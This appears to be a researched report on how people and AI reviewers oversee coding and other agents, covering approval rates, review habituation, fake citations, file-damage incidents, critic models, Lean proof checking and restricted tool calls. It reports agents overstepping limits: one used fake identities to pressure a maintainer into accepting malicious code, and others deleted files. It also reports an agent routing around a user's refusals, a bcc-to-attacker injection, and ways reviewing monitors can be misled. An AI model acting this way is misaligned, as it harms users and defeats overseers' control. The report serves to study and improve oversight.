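Users' settings are better evidence that many don't review individual commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts switched off, and 62% of users have either used this mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Almost half of users of the command-line version have written a standing rule that allows some shell commands. Many of these rules let the agent run any Python program, and so do almost anything. Some of these users may work in an isolated environment where mistakes do little damage. Even so, the 97% covers only the commands that users were asked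 about.

Developers object much more often to what an agent has done than to what it is about to do. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. The developers interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and objected in another 45.7%, usually to correct it or report that something had failed.

The contrast with the 97% arises partly because the two figures count different things. The sessions contain about 229,000 user messages and 2 million tool calls, or roughly nine calls per message. If each objection had instead been a refusal of a single call, the developers would have approved about 94% of calls.

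The developers also discarded much of the agents' code, keeping only 59% of it in the versions they saved. That share rose to 65% in sessions where the agent wrote virtually all of the saved code. Baumann and colleagues say the higher share could mean that the code was better or that users checked it less closely. An automated scanner found about 3.8 times as many new security flaws per line in these sessions as in code that people wrote themselves, which suggests less scrutiny. However, the developers were early adopters, and people may use agents this way mostly for projects where security matters little.

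### Comparing harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual-approval and auto mode sessions that its safety system had already flagged for review. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting data from a live service, appeared in 6.3% of the manual sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

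These percentages depend on how many harmless sessions the safety system flags. Suppose there were 10,000 manual sessions and 10,000 auto mode sessions, and 63 of each contained serious harm. If the system flagged all the harmful sessions, but flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions in total, then 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions would contain serious harm, even though harm was equally common in both modes.

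Users also choose which mode to work in. Anthropic recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. If users follow this advice, manual sessions will include more of the work that could cause serious harm. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the classifier prevents more harm than people do, and the company's experiment with 1,053 testers is a better test.

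### How code review changes with experience

Logs of the same reviewers over time can show whether their habits change. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) analysed 11,429 reviews of AI-written code changes by 400 repeat reviewers. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Reviews also took several times as long to arrive, perhaps because the reviewers had more work waiting.

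A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), found that approval of agent-written changes still rose with a reviewer's experience after accounting for the date of each review. The date itself made almost no difference, so improvements in the agents don't easily explain the rise. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects didn't rise. But experienced reviewers may have learned which tasks suit an agent, and if so, some of the extra approvals were deserved. The follow-up also looked for signs of declining effort in the wording of comments, but these were hard to detect, partly because half of the comments had 11 words or fewer.

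Other records suggest that oversight has become more common. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that in mid-2025 more than half of the AI-written changes that projects accepted had received no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written changes. The paper presents this as the opposite of the habituation finding, but they could both be true if reviews have become more common but less thorough.

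Agarwal and colleagues found that AI-written code changes get more independent review than human-written ones if the developer who asked the agent to write the code counts as an independent reviewer, and less if that developer counts as the author. That developer was the only person who examined the code for 40.1% of AI-written changes. The corresponding figure for human-written changes was 21.5%.

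### False citations in published papers

References are among the easiest parts of a scientific paper to check, because the cited work either exists or doesn't. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. Some real works are hard to find, for instance because software garbled the title, so the researchers measured how often references were untraceable before AI writing tools became common and counted only the increase since then. They estimate that papers in four large collections cited 146,932 non-existent works in 2025, assuming the trend up to August continued to the end of the year.

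Most of these references were spread thinly across papers that otherwise cited real work, so a few random checks would usually miss them.

Later checks removed few of the non-existent references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those submitted to a major preprint site, where researchers post papers before peer review, got past its moderators. The moderators don't set out to check references, and may have rejected the papers containing the rest for unrelated faults. Among biology preprints that later appeared in journals, authors, reviewers and editors together removed only 14.7% of the non-existent references before publication.

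That is the closest thing to a catch rate in published records, and it mostly reflects how rarely people check. In the survey for *GhostCite*, 23 of 30 peer reviewers said they don't check references thoroughly, and 24 said they had never suspected a fake one.

The same study shows how much work a thorough check takes. Its software scanned 2.2 million citations in 56,381 computer science papers and flagged 2,530 as suspicious. A team of 16 spent about a month checking these by hand. They found that 739 were invalid, 1,301 were valid, and the rest pointed to websites and other non-academic sources.

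AI didn't cause all the invalid citations. From 2020 to 2024, an average of 0.89% of papers contained at least one, and in 2025 the share rose to 1.61%. One wrong title appeared in 16 papers, possibly because a website's "cite" button supplied it.

Researchers describe themselves as more careful than this record suggests. In the survey, 86.7% said they verify references, but 41.5% admitted copying reference entries without checking them. Someone who checks most references and copies a few could honestly say both, but *GhostCite* treats the combination as a sign that people overstate how careful they are.

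False citations are also easiest to detect when the cited work doesn't exist. Zhao and colleagues believe that papers more often cite a real work for a claim it doesn't contain, as the traveller's agent did with *Candide*, but nobody yet has a reliable way to count these cases.

### Reports of damaged files

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports about coding agents and files, of which 158 describe confirmed harm. The others describe demonstrated attacks or weaknesses that hadn't yet caused known damage. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an agent label all 290 and reviewed its labels.

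They found that the user's review, or the lack of it, contributed to 105 of the 290 problems. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. The uninformative prompts described earlier contributed to 31, and six involved both.

Only the 31 are evidence about how well people judge prompts, since nobody was judging anything in most of the 80. But the two problems are connected. Zhong and colleagues argue that frequent, uninformative prompts lead users to allow everything. Safeguards that get in the way of ordinary work can also lead users to turn them off. One user of the coding product Cursor turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

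In 83% of the reports that indicated when the user noticed the harm, the user noticed it immediately. The share of all agents' mistakes that users notice immediately is probably much lower, because people can't report a loss they haven't noticed. Even after noticing the harm, users couldn't fully undo it in 40% of the cases where the outcome was known.

### A harmful change that a reviewer refused

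The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which some agents took harmful actions on the real internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It created several fake identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who recognised the problem and refused the change.

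The case is weak evidence about how agents behave in ordinary use, because AISI had given them open internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters. It is better evidence about human review than most incidents, because investigators searched the records of all 122 test runs for similar behaviour. If someone else had accepted a harmful change, the investigators would probably have found it.

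Even so, this case involved only one maintainer and one change. Open-source maintainers routinely receive code from strangers and lose little by refusing it, whereas a developer who has asked her own agent for a change has less reason to be suspicious. AISI warns that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Its staff discovered the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began, when a security system detected unusual data leaving the test machines.

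### Checks that could not find what was missing

An overseer can check carefully and still be unable to find the error. *What My Checks Missed After an AI Agent Deleted 474 Files* is an owner's account of such a case. The owner asked an agent to clean up a folder of personal notes, and the agent gathered the bookmarked links into a table and deleted 474 files.

*What My Checks Missed After an AI Agent Deleted 474 Files* reports that the owner then counted the deletions, opened four files that the agent said it had kept, and compared about eight rows of the table with the original notes. Everything matched. Later that night, a separately written program found 196 links that weren't in the table. The agent's version had copied only the first link from each note, and 90 notes contained more than one.

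The eight rows came from notes with a single link. Reading the rows more carefully wouldn't have revealed a missing link, because a missing link has no row. The owner concluded that a check for completeness has to start from the notes.

Even a small check in that direction would probably have worked. If each of the table's 723 rows came from a different note, about one note in eight contained further links, and a random sample of eight notes would have included at least one such note about 65% of the time. The owner recovered the links from the deleted files, which were still in the folder's version history.

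### What developers say they check

Interviews and surveys can show what people look at and why they stop looking. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission prompts, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said they "stopped caring" after repeatedly seeing similar requests.

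People's behaviour suggests that they are less careful than this. If nearly half of the testers in Anthropic's experiment had read every prompt carefully, they would probably have rejected far more than 13.6% of the clearly dangerous commands. The practitioners may be more careful than the testers, who had none of their own files at risk. But Salerno and colleagues suspect that people underreport how much their attention has declined.

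In the survey, 73% of practitioners said they fully understood what their agents do, but 62.6% doubted that agents always do what they claim, so at least a third must have given both answers. In the interviews, where people had to explain themselves, almost half described partial understanding or none. Programmers who missed silent defects were similarly confident in their code.

About three quarters of practitioners said they check requests more carefully when they could do more damage, such as requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. This is a sensible way to use limited attention, but Anthropic's overall approval rate can't be used to confirm that they do this, because it combines dangerous and harmless requests.

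One interviewee refused several requests from OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Codex then stopped asking and continued with a different approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it respected the earlier refusals.

Developers who review agents' code carefully don't necessarily review agents' actions carefully. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about how they check both. Of those who said they carefully review most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference could easily be due to chance.

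This threshold is easy to meet, since a developer who often approves internet access without close review counts even if she examines everything else. By type of action, the share who often approved actions without close review ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet and other outside services. Developers who compared the old and new versions of code line by line were more careful about four of the seven types, including destructive commands.

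Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. This could be because people who rely heavily on agents hear of more problems and also approve more actions. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, but these are only rough measures of reliance.

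Only 20% of the developers said they log or audit what their agents do. The rest would have trouble finding out later which actions they had approved by mistake.

Most of these findings come from software developers, who can at least read the code and commands. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. It concludes that overseers need to know what a system can do, see what it is doing, control it and step in before small deviations cause serious failures. It argues that the companies that build and deploy agents should share responsibility for meeting these needs, because users can't meet all of them on their own.

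### Whether using agents erodes the skill to oversee them

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people will get worse at overseeing agents the more they use them. They build on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As a machine takes over more of a job, its operator gets less practice and knows less about the current situation, but still has to step in when something unusual goes wrong.

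Agents could weaken oversight in several ways. An experienced programmer who stops writing code may lose the skill needed to spot mistakes in it, and a beginner may never acquire that skill. Someone who only watches an agent work also has a poorer grasp of what it has done so far. If developers train agents on the approvals of tired overseers, the agents may learn to write confident summaries that leave out the difficult parts.

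The evidence for declining attention is stronger than the evidence for lost skill. The rising approval rates in *Habituation at the Gate* fit either explanation, because a reviewer who writes fewer comments may have stopped looking or may no longer know what to look for. The difference matters because a break or a warning may restore attention, while a lost skill takes time to relearn.

As evidence of skill loss, Mitchell and colleagues cite research on other kinds of automation, developers' own reports, and an early study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who used AI to write essays. The essay study and the developers' reports don't measure whether people catch fewer errors after a year of overseeing agents.

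One objection is that people will learn to oversee agents, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people using a search engine evaluate pages, whereas people using an agent are asked to authorise actions while a long plan is already under way. They also say that agents are changing too quickly for people to keep up. Agarwal and colleagues found a sharp fall in unreviewed AI-written changes, which is some evidence that people are adapting, but it doesn't show that they review the changes well.

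Employers could test for a decline directly. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors, which they call canaries, in an agent's output and recording whether the overseer catches them. An overseer who misses several could take a break, move to another task or retrain. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that people regularly do the underlying work without AI to keep their skills.

Ordinary logs don't show how many errors there were to catch, but an employer who used canaries would know. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use the results to judge employees' performance. Overseers who expect planted errors may also look harder, so the measured catch rate could be higher than it was before the employer introduced canaries.

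## Tests of tools that help people check

Some tools for overseeing AI help a person judge, for instance by pointing out a possible bug, much as a spellchecker underlines a word and leaves the writer to decide whether it is wrong. Others judge in the person's place, as autocorrect does, and the person sees only the cases the tool passes on. Each tool takes over a different part of the work, and the overseer has to trust it with that part.

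| Tool | What the machine takes over | What the person still does | What she now has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model that comments on code | Much of the search for bugs | Decides which comments are right | That the model hasn't missed a bug she stopped looking for |
| A model that reviews every code change | The search, and the choice of what to mention | Acts on the comments she gets | That no comment means no serious bug |
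| A model that approves an agent's actions | Nearly all approvals | Sets the limits and decides rare cases | The model's reading of what she would allow |
| A proof checker | Checking every step of a proof | Confirms that the formal statement says what it should | The checking program |

### A critic that points out bugs

In Irons and colleagues' experiment, people who read an AI's explanation of why an answer was right became less likely to notice errors. OpenAI had earlier tested a model that looks for faults instead. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to point out problems in code written by ChatGPT.

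In one example, ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only if they are in the folder `/safedir`. Its code checked whether the file's path began with `/safedir`. CriticGPT commented that files in a folder with a similar name could pass this check. A reviewer might never think of that but can confirm it in seconds, because `/safedir2/passwords` also begins with `/safedir`. CriticGPT's other comments on the code overstated how serious some issues were.

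To measure how many bugs people and models find, the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT. Other contractors then reviewed the code, alone or starting from CriticGPT's comments. These reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and typically spent about 50 minutes on a review.

CriticGPT alone caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors alone. Contractors with its help wrote much more thorough reviews than those without it, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's own. CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs far more often than people did. Contractors using it reported more of these than unaided contractors but fewer than CriticGPT alone, probably because they deleted some of its false comments. They often kept or deleted CriticGPT's comments but less often added their own, so the model did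 most of the searching and they mainly removed false alarms.

When contractors compared reviews of code containing bugs that ChatGPT had made naturally, they preferred the team's review to the unaided person's 60.4% of the time. These bugs were easier for people to find than the inserted ones, since a person had already caught each one once. McAleese and colleagues think the unaided contractors did badly mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, but also because they didn't know some of the software libraries.

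Reviewers can check thoroughly and still reach the wrong verdict. In a separate test, contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming problem, one right and one wrong, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running any code. Comments from an early version of the critic didn't significantly help them. The researchers had generated many solutions to find wrong ones that would fool people, and the critic also missed the errors in most of these.

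The critic also helped people recheck ordinary chatbot answers, most of which weren't code. McAleese and colleagues ran it on answers that a contractor had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a person rechecking the answer found it serious enough to lower the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without the critic, a second contractor gave a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. The difference is partly because the 24% covers only answers the critic flagged, but flagging the answers that most need a second look is also useful.

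In a debate, a second AI can answer the critic. McAleese and colleagues cite experiments in which judges chose between answers to questions about short science fiction stories they hadn't read. Judges were right more often when the debaters were more persuasive, which is encouraging because more persuasive debaters could also have misled them more. But each question came with a short list of possible answers, one of them correct. An overseer deciding whether a 60-step trajectory did what she wanted has no such list, and she may not have decided what counts as correct.

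### A reviewer for every code change

OpenAI now has a model review every code change its engineers propose. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) explains how this reviewer differs from CriticGPT. Most earlier reviewers received only the changed lines and perhaps a little of the surrounding code, so they could easily miss that another file depended on the old behaviour. The new one can open any file in the project and run code, which helped it catch more critical bugs and raise fewer false alarms.

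OpenAI also designed it to keep quiet about many of its suspicions, because developers stop using a tool that keeps raising false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues want each comment to be worth more than it costs, as measured by

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a comment about a real bug saves an hour, checking it takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm does as much harm as losing another 20 minutes. The comment is then worth making if it is more than 37.5% likely to be correct. If catching the bug would save ten hours, the threshold drops to about 5%. A reviewer that comments only when fairly sure therefore works better for minor bugs than for disastrous ones.

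Developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the comments, which is only a rough measure of how many comments were right. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) said that even very experienced engineers find it hard to judge a comment on code that isn't theirs. Several times, Trębacz had thought a comment was wrong and found out only after an hour's work that it was right.

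The absence of a comment is even harder to judge. The reviewer commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by OpenAI's agent Codex, so for the other 64% the developer had no comment to check. OpenAI tested how many known bugs the reviewer catches, but an earlier reviewing model had found those bugs, so the test can't measure how often the reviewer misses bugs that the earlier model also missed. Trębacz said people had already begun to rely on the review for verification.

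The same underlying model writes and reviews the code, so it may overlook its own mistakes. To watch for this, OpenAI compares how often the reviewer finds real problems in code written by Codex and by people. Developers acted on 46% of the reviewer's comments on Codex's code and 53% of those on human code, which Trębacz and colleagues consider similar. But if the reviewer found fewer problems in Codex's code, the code could be better or the reviewer could be missing more.

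### Approving actions without the user

OpenAI has also replaced most of Codex's permission prompts with a reviewing model, as Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. Codex normally works in a sandbox, where it can read files, change those in a chosen folder and run local commands, but can't use the internet. Previously, any action outside these limits needed the user's approval. With Auto-review, a second agent considers what the user asked for and how much harm the action could do. It then approves the action or refuses it and gives a reason.

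Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewing agent, which approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user about the other three. In manual mode, the user would have had to decide on all 720. Overall, OpenAI estimates that Codex stops for a human about 200 times less often.

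The user now judges three actions in 10,000. She relies on the reviewing agent's judgment for the 713 approved actions. On artificial test cases, the agent refused 90.3% of actions that went dangerously beyond the request. Anthropic's classifier, by comparison, blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to paid testers and, in an earlier test, 83% of real actions that went too far. The reviewing agent also refused 99.3% of attempts by attackers to run their own code or steal data, but only 90.2% when the test included deleting and tampering with data. According to Trębacz and colleagues, most of the additional misses weren't serious.

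In a sample of actions that users had approved, the reviewing agent refused 0.9%. At that rate it would refuse six or seven of 720 actions, so the seven refusals aren't evidence that Codex attempted seven harmful actions. Some refusals in that sample may have been right, though, because users approve some dangerous actions too.

The reviewing agent also never sees what Codex does inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could do harm there, or make a harmful request look innocent. Their testers found ways to mislead the reviewing agent into approving commands.

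### Rules that nobody wrote down

A reviewing model can compare an action with the user's request, but it has to guess at anything the user left unsaid. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* examines real cases in which its classifier let an agent exceed what the user had authorised. In most of them, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a pull request hasn't agreed to a force-push, which can overwrite other people's work.

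Code can also violate a rule that is well known in one profession but never mentioned in the program. Zietsman (2026) planted bugs in short functions and asked AI models to review them without a specification. Claude caught five textbook bugs, such as a mistake about leap years, in all 25 reviews. Four models then reviewed five functions that broke specialist rules, five times each, and caught the bug in 57 of the 100 reviews.

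In medical coding, the external cause of an injury can't be the main diagnosis. If someone breaks a leg falling off a ladder, the main diagnosis is the broken leg, not the fall. None of the 20 reviews caught a function that broke this rule. Another function swapped the fuel reserves required for jet and piston aircraft. Gemini caught this every time, but Claude called the swapped figures correct in all five of its reviews. A model from another company can therefore help, but only if it knows the rule.

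Tests based on the written rules caught all the bugs, but their author knew where the bugs were, which gave the tests an unfair advantage. The experiments were also very small, and two of the four models came from the same family. Still, the experiments show that several models can agree on a wrong verdict, so their agreement is weak evidence when they might all lack the same knowledge.

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports a larger and newer experiment in which three Claude 5.5 models reviewed 90 changes to Django, a widely used web framework. The models had the request for each change and could run code. All 90 changes had passed a benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong by stricter standards. Each model reviewed every change at low, medium and high effort. Depending on the model and effort, the models accepted between 45% and 78% of the wrong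 changes and rejected between 6% and 20% of the correct ones.

Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort did best, but if one in six changes were wrong before its review, about one in 11 of the changes it accepted would still be wrong.

Many of its apparent mistakes concerned behaviour that the request may not have required.

| Did the request require the behaviour that the change got wrong? | Wrong changes | Accepted by Opus at high effort |
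|---|---|---|
| Yes | 6 | 1 |
| Unclear | 14 | 7 |
| No | 32 | 17 |

The other three wrong changes had no failing test, and Opus rejected all of them. The table is tentative because one AI model, also Opus, decided what each request required. If its labels are right, a reviewer who judged only by the request could reasonably have accepted many of these changes, though the software's users might still have wanted the missing behaviour.

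Across all settings, the models accepted wrong changes 290 times, even though their comments named the defect in 111 of these reviews. An overseer who saw only "pass" would not have learned about the defect. Reading the comments would have let her decide whether it mattered, but she would also have had to read many comments about things that didn't matter. AI models judged which comments named the defect, and no person checked their judgments.

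### Seventeen million lines that nobody could read

A proof checker doesn't need to guess what anyone wanted, because a person has already written it down in a formal language. Lean is a programming language for mathematics with such a checker. A very simple theorem in Lean looks like this:

```lean
theorem two_plus_two : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl
```

The proof of `2 + 2 = 4` in Lean is `rfl`, which means that both sides are the same once Lean calculates them. If the 4 were changed to a 5, Lean would reject the proof. Longer proofs combine many such steps, and a small program called the kernel checks them all.

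Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and published it on 20 November 2026. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean. Reading one line a second for eight hours a day, without stopping to think, a person would need about 590 days to finish it. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that versions in ordinary mathematical writing ran to more than 250,000 pages.

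Mathematicians were nevertheless able to confirm within a day that the proof was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four things they checked:

1. The formal statement says what the Riemann hypothesis says.
2. The code compiles, which dozens of people confirmed.
3. The code proves exactly that statement and not a similar one.
4. The proof is valid according to several independent checkers.

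Computers did most of the work for the last three, but the first needs people who understand both Lean and the mathematics. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, ζ, whose zeros are closely connected to how prime numbers are distributed. It says that

if ζ(*s*) = 0 and *s* is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of *s* is ½

If someone had accidentally written a formal version that also made an exception for every *s* whose real part isn't ½, that version would have been trivially true, and Lean would have accepted a very short proof of it. But Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a formal statement that experts had carefully vetted. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.

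Alpöge's release also proves a more general hypothesis about related functions, and its formal statements weren't already in Mathlib. *The Twenty Lines*, on the website Artificial Wasteland, goes through these statements clause by clause. In two of them, a strict inequality excludes zeros that don't fit the pattern, so replacing `<` with `≤` would make the statement false. The gym's function had a similar one-character bug. That slip would have been harmless here, because nobody can prove a false statement in a sound system. A slip that made the statement too weak would be more dangerous, since Lean would accept the proof.

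People also have to trust the checking program. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports that powerful AI models led to a brief surge in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Some people worried that an AI might exploit such a bug to fake a proof, although Breitner hasn't seen one do so unless asked to. One safeguard is to use several independently written checkers, since they are unlikely to share a bug. Another is to use a checker that comes with its own correctness proof. Breitner had just created one called con-leche, and it accepted the Riemann proof.

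The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran a separate set of checks with help from Claude Code. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems depended on no axioms beyond Lean's standard three. An AI related to the one that found the proof therefore also helped to check it. This matters much less than it would if a model had reviewed the proof, because the checkers are ordinary programs and anyone can rerun Rubinstein's published scripts.

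None of this explains why the hypothesis is true. Rubinstein is writing a guide to the proof with the help of AI models. By 22 November, the guide was 265 pages long but still relied on 13 unproved assumptions. Three days later, a team at Anthropic released a shorter version of the Lean proof, about 76,000 lines long, which also passed Rubinstein's checks. This version may be easier to study, but it didn't make people more sure of the result, because the longer one had already passed the checkers.

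### Proofs without a checker

People have to do more of the checking when a proof comes as ordinary text. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model about 372 mathematical problems. The company withdrew three within a day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error rate was still unknown at that point, because nobody could have read all the manuscripts carefully in a day.

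The Xena Project, a blog about Lean, reported in November that about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer could check. Someone has to read the other 400 or so, or translate them into Lean. A proof checker would reject a step that depended on a wrong sign, which a human reader could miss.

AI models can help people read proofs. In the same week as Alpöge's release, another mathematician's draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, 940 pages long and written by a person. Torres reports that readers using AI models pointed out problems in it within hours. A reported problem gives mathematicians a particular step to examine, but if the models had found nothing, the proof could still have been wrong.

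Even for the manuscripts with code, someone has to confirm that each formal statement matches the claim in the text. The Riemann hypothesis is famous, and experts had vetted its formal statement before anyone had a proof. But a new theorem about an obscure problem may have a formal statement that only its AI author has examined.

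## Should agents be limited to checkable channels

Mathematicians could trust a proof they hadn't read because Lean accepts only steps that its kernel can check. Developers could treat agents similarly. Instead of helping people check whatever an agent does, they could limit the agent to actions that people can check. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. People with suitable tools can reliably judge actions in some channels.
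2. Developers can confine an agent to those channels.
3. A confined agent can't cause serious harm by another route.
4. The added safety is worth the lost usefulness.

Whether the premises hold can depend on the kind of work. A bank can list nearly everything a payment agent needs to do, but nobody can write such a list for an agent doing open-ended research.

### One payment in two forms

Suppose the hotel in Lisbon wants a deposit of 150 euros, and the traveller's agent can run any shell command. It asks her to approve this one:

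```
python3 pay.py deposit.json
```

The overseer would have to read both files to learn who gets the money and how much. Even then, another program could change the files after she clicked "allow".

Now suppose the agent has no shell and can pay only through a tool with fixed fields:

```json
{
  "tool": "pay_deposit",
  "payee": "Hotel Aurora",
  "account": "PT50 0002 0123 1234 5678 9015 4",
  "amount_eur": 150.00,
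  "booking": "LX-4471"
}
```

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, built a system for approving such calls. A program on a separate computer, which the agent can't reach, checks that the call contains only permitted fields. It then writes the approval message from those fields, so the agent can't misdescribe the payment. The user reads and approves the message on her phone, which signs the exact details with a secret key. The program then makes that payment. If the agent resubmits the call with a different amount, the program refuses it. For remote payments, European rules already require a similar link between the payer's approval code and the amount and payee on the screen.

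| What the traveller wants to know | Shell command | Restricted call |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the money, and how much? | She has to read two files | The message shows both |
| Can it do anything else? | Yes, almost anything she can do on her computer | No, it can only make one payment |
| Can the details change after she approves? | Yes | No |
| Does the account belong to the hotel? | She has to find the account number, then ask the hotel | She has to ask the hotel |
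| Does she owe a deposit? | She has to check the booking | She has to check the booking |

The restricted call doesn't verify the payment for her, but the remaining checks take a few minutes and no knowledge of programming.

Many products don't tie an approval to an exact action. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten systems for running agents and could test this in eight. In four of those, the action could change after approval.

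### Can people judge restricted actions?

A clear message helps only if the approver reads it. Kodathala and colleagues tested their messages on 15 language models and some simulated approvers, but not on people. In one test, a user asked the agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent blind-copied an attacker without mentioning it. All 15 models approved the email when they saw only the agent's description, and all refused when they saw the message built from the call. Across 23 attacks, seeing the built message raised the models' catch rate from 30% to 98%.

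The models also refused 16% of harmless actions, compared with none when they relied on the agent's description. Most of these refusals were due to a flaw in the test, which used placeholder text instead of realistic email content. Without those refusals, the false alarm rate would have been about 2%.

So the messages contained enough information to catch nearly all the attacks, but people may not read as closely as models do. In a simulation, attacks succeeded 54% of the time against an approver who believed the agent's explanation, even when the correct details appeared beside it. When the researchers removed the explanation, the success rate fell to 5%. Flooding a simulated person with requests still worked 45–60% of the time. These figures depend on the researchers' assumptions about people, but hiding the agent's explanation seems a sensible precaution.

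Fixed fields don't suit shell commands, whose effects depend on the files they use. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which normally deletes old build files and rebuilds a program. In one project, it also deletes the source code because the project's `Makefile` includes a command to do so. Instead of relying on fixed fields, a developer can preview a command's effects.

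The Caper system saves the state of the project and runs an agent's command with the network switched off. It then reports which files the command changed, which secrets it read and where it tried to connect. If the approver allows the command, Caper keeps the result. If not, Caper restores the saved state and gives the agent the reason for the refusal.

The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command ran a tool that destroyed files. Each task also had a harmless version with the same request and command. The approver was again a model.

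| What the approver saw | Tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No approver | 71.6% | – |
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, with observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without observed effects, the approver prevented harm largely by blocking most commands, good or bad. Observing the effects let it tell the two apart.

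A weaker model benefited less. The report cut its false alarms from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. An approver still has to recognise that a reported effect is harmful, and a user who can't read code may also find this difficult. The reports were short, with a median of 0.9 kilobytes (roughly 150 words) on a second benchmark.

Caper can't safely preview a real payment or email, because it can't take back anything that leaves the computer. A malicious tool could also behave well during the preview and do its damage later.

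Neither experiment supports the first premise for people. Yan's participants read plain descriptions of each action and still approved much of the overreach. But limits can reduce the number of decisions people have to make, because software can check some limits itself, such as whether a payment is under 200 euros. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) found that agents with limits on where information could flow interrupted the user 1.5 to 2.6 times less often than an agent without them, while completing the same share of tasks.

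### Can developers confine an agent?

Developers can enforce a list of permitted functions without relying on the agent to obey it. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) puts the agent in an isolated compartment controlled by seL4, an operating system kernel (the core program that limits what other programs can do). The kernel lets the agent call only the listed functions, so an attacker who tricks the agent can't add to the list.

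Deciding what belongs on the list is harder. The seL4 experiment used AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents tasks such as paying a bill and plants an attacker's instructions in the data they read. For each task, the researchers permitted the functions used in the benchmark's solution, but people who delegate real work rarely have the solution in advance.

Yan tested whether a model could sort tools to help enforce rules such as "never delete anything". The model read each tool's name, description and list of inputs, and labelled what the tool could do. Three people labelled the same 120 tools for comparison. When Yan simulated a "never" rule for each type of action, the system failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked and stopped 4% of the others. Asking the user whenever the model was unsure cut the misses to 11%, but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%.

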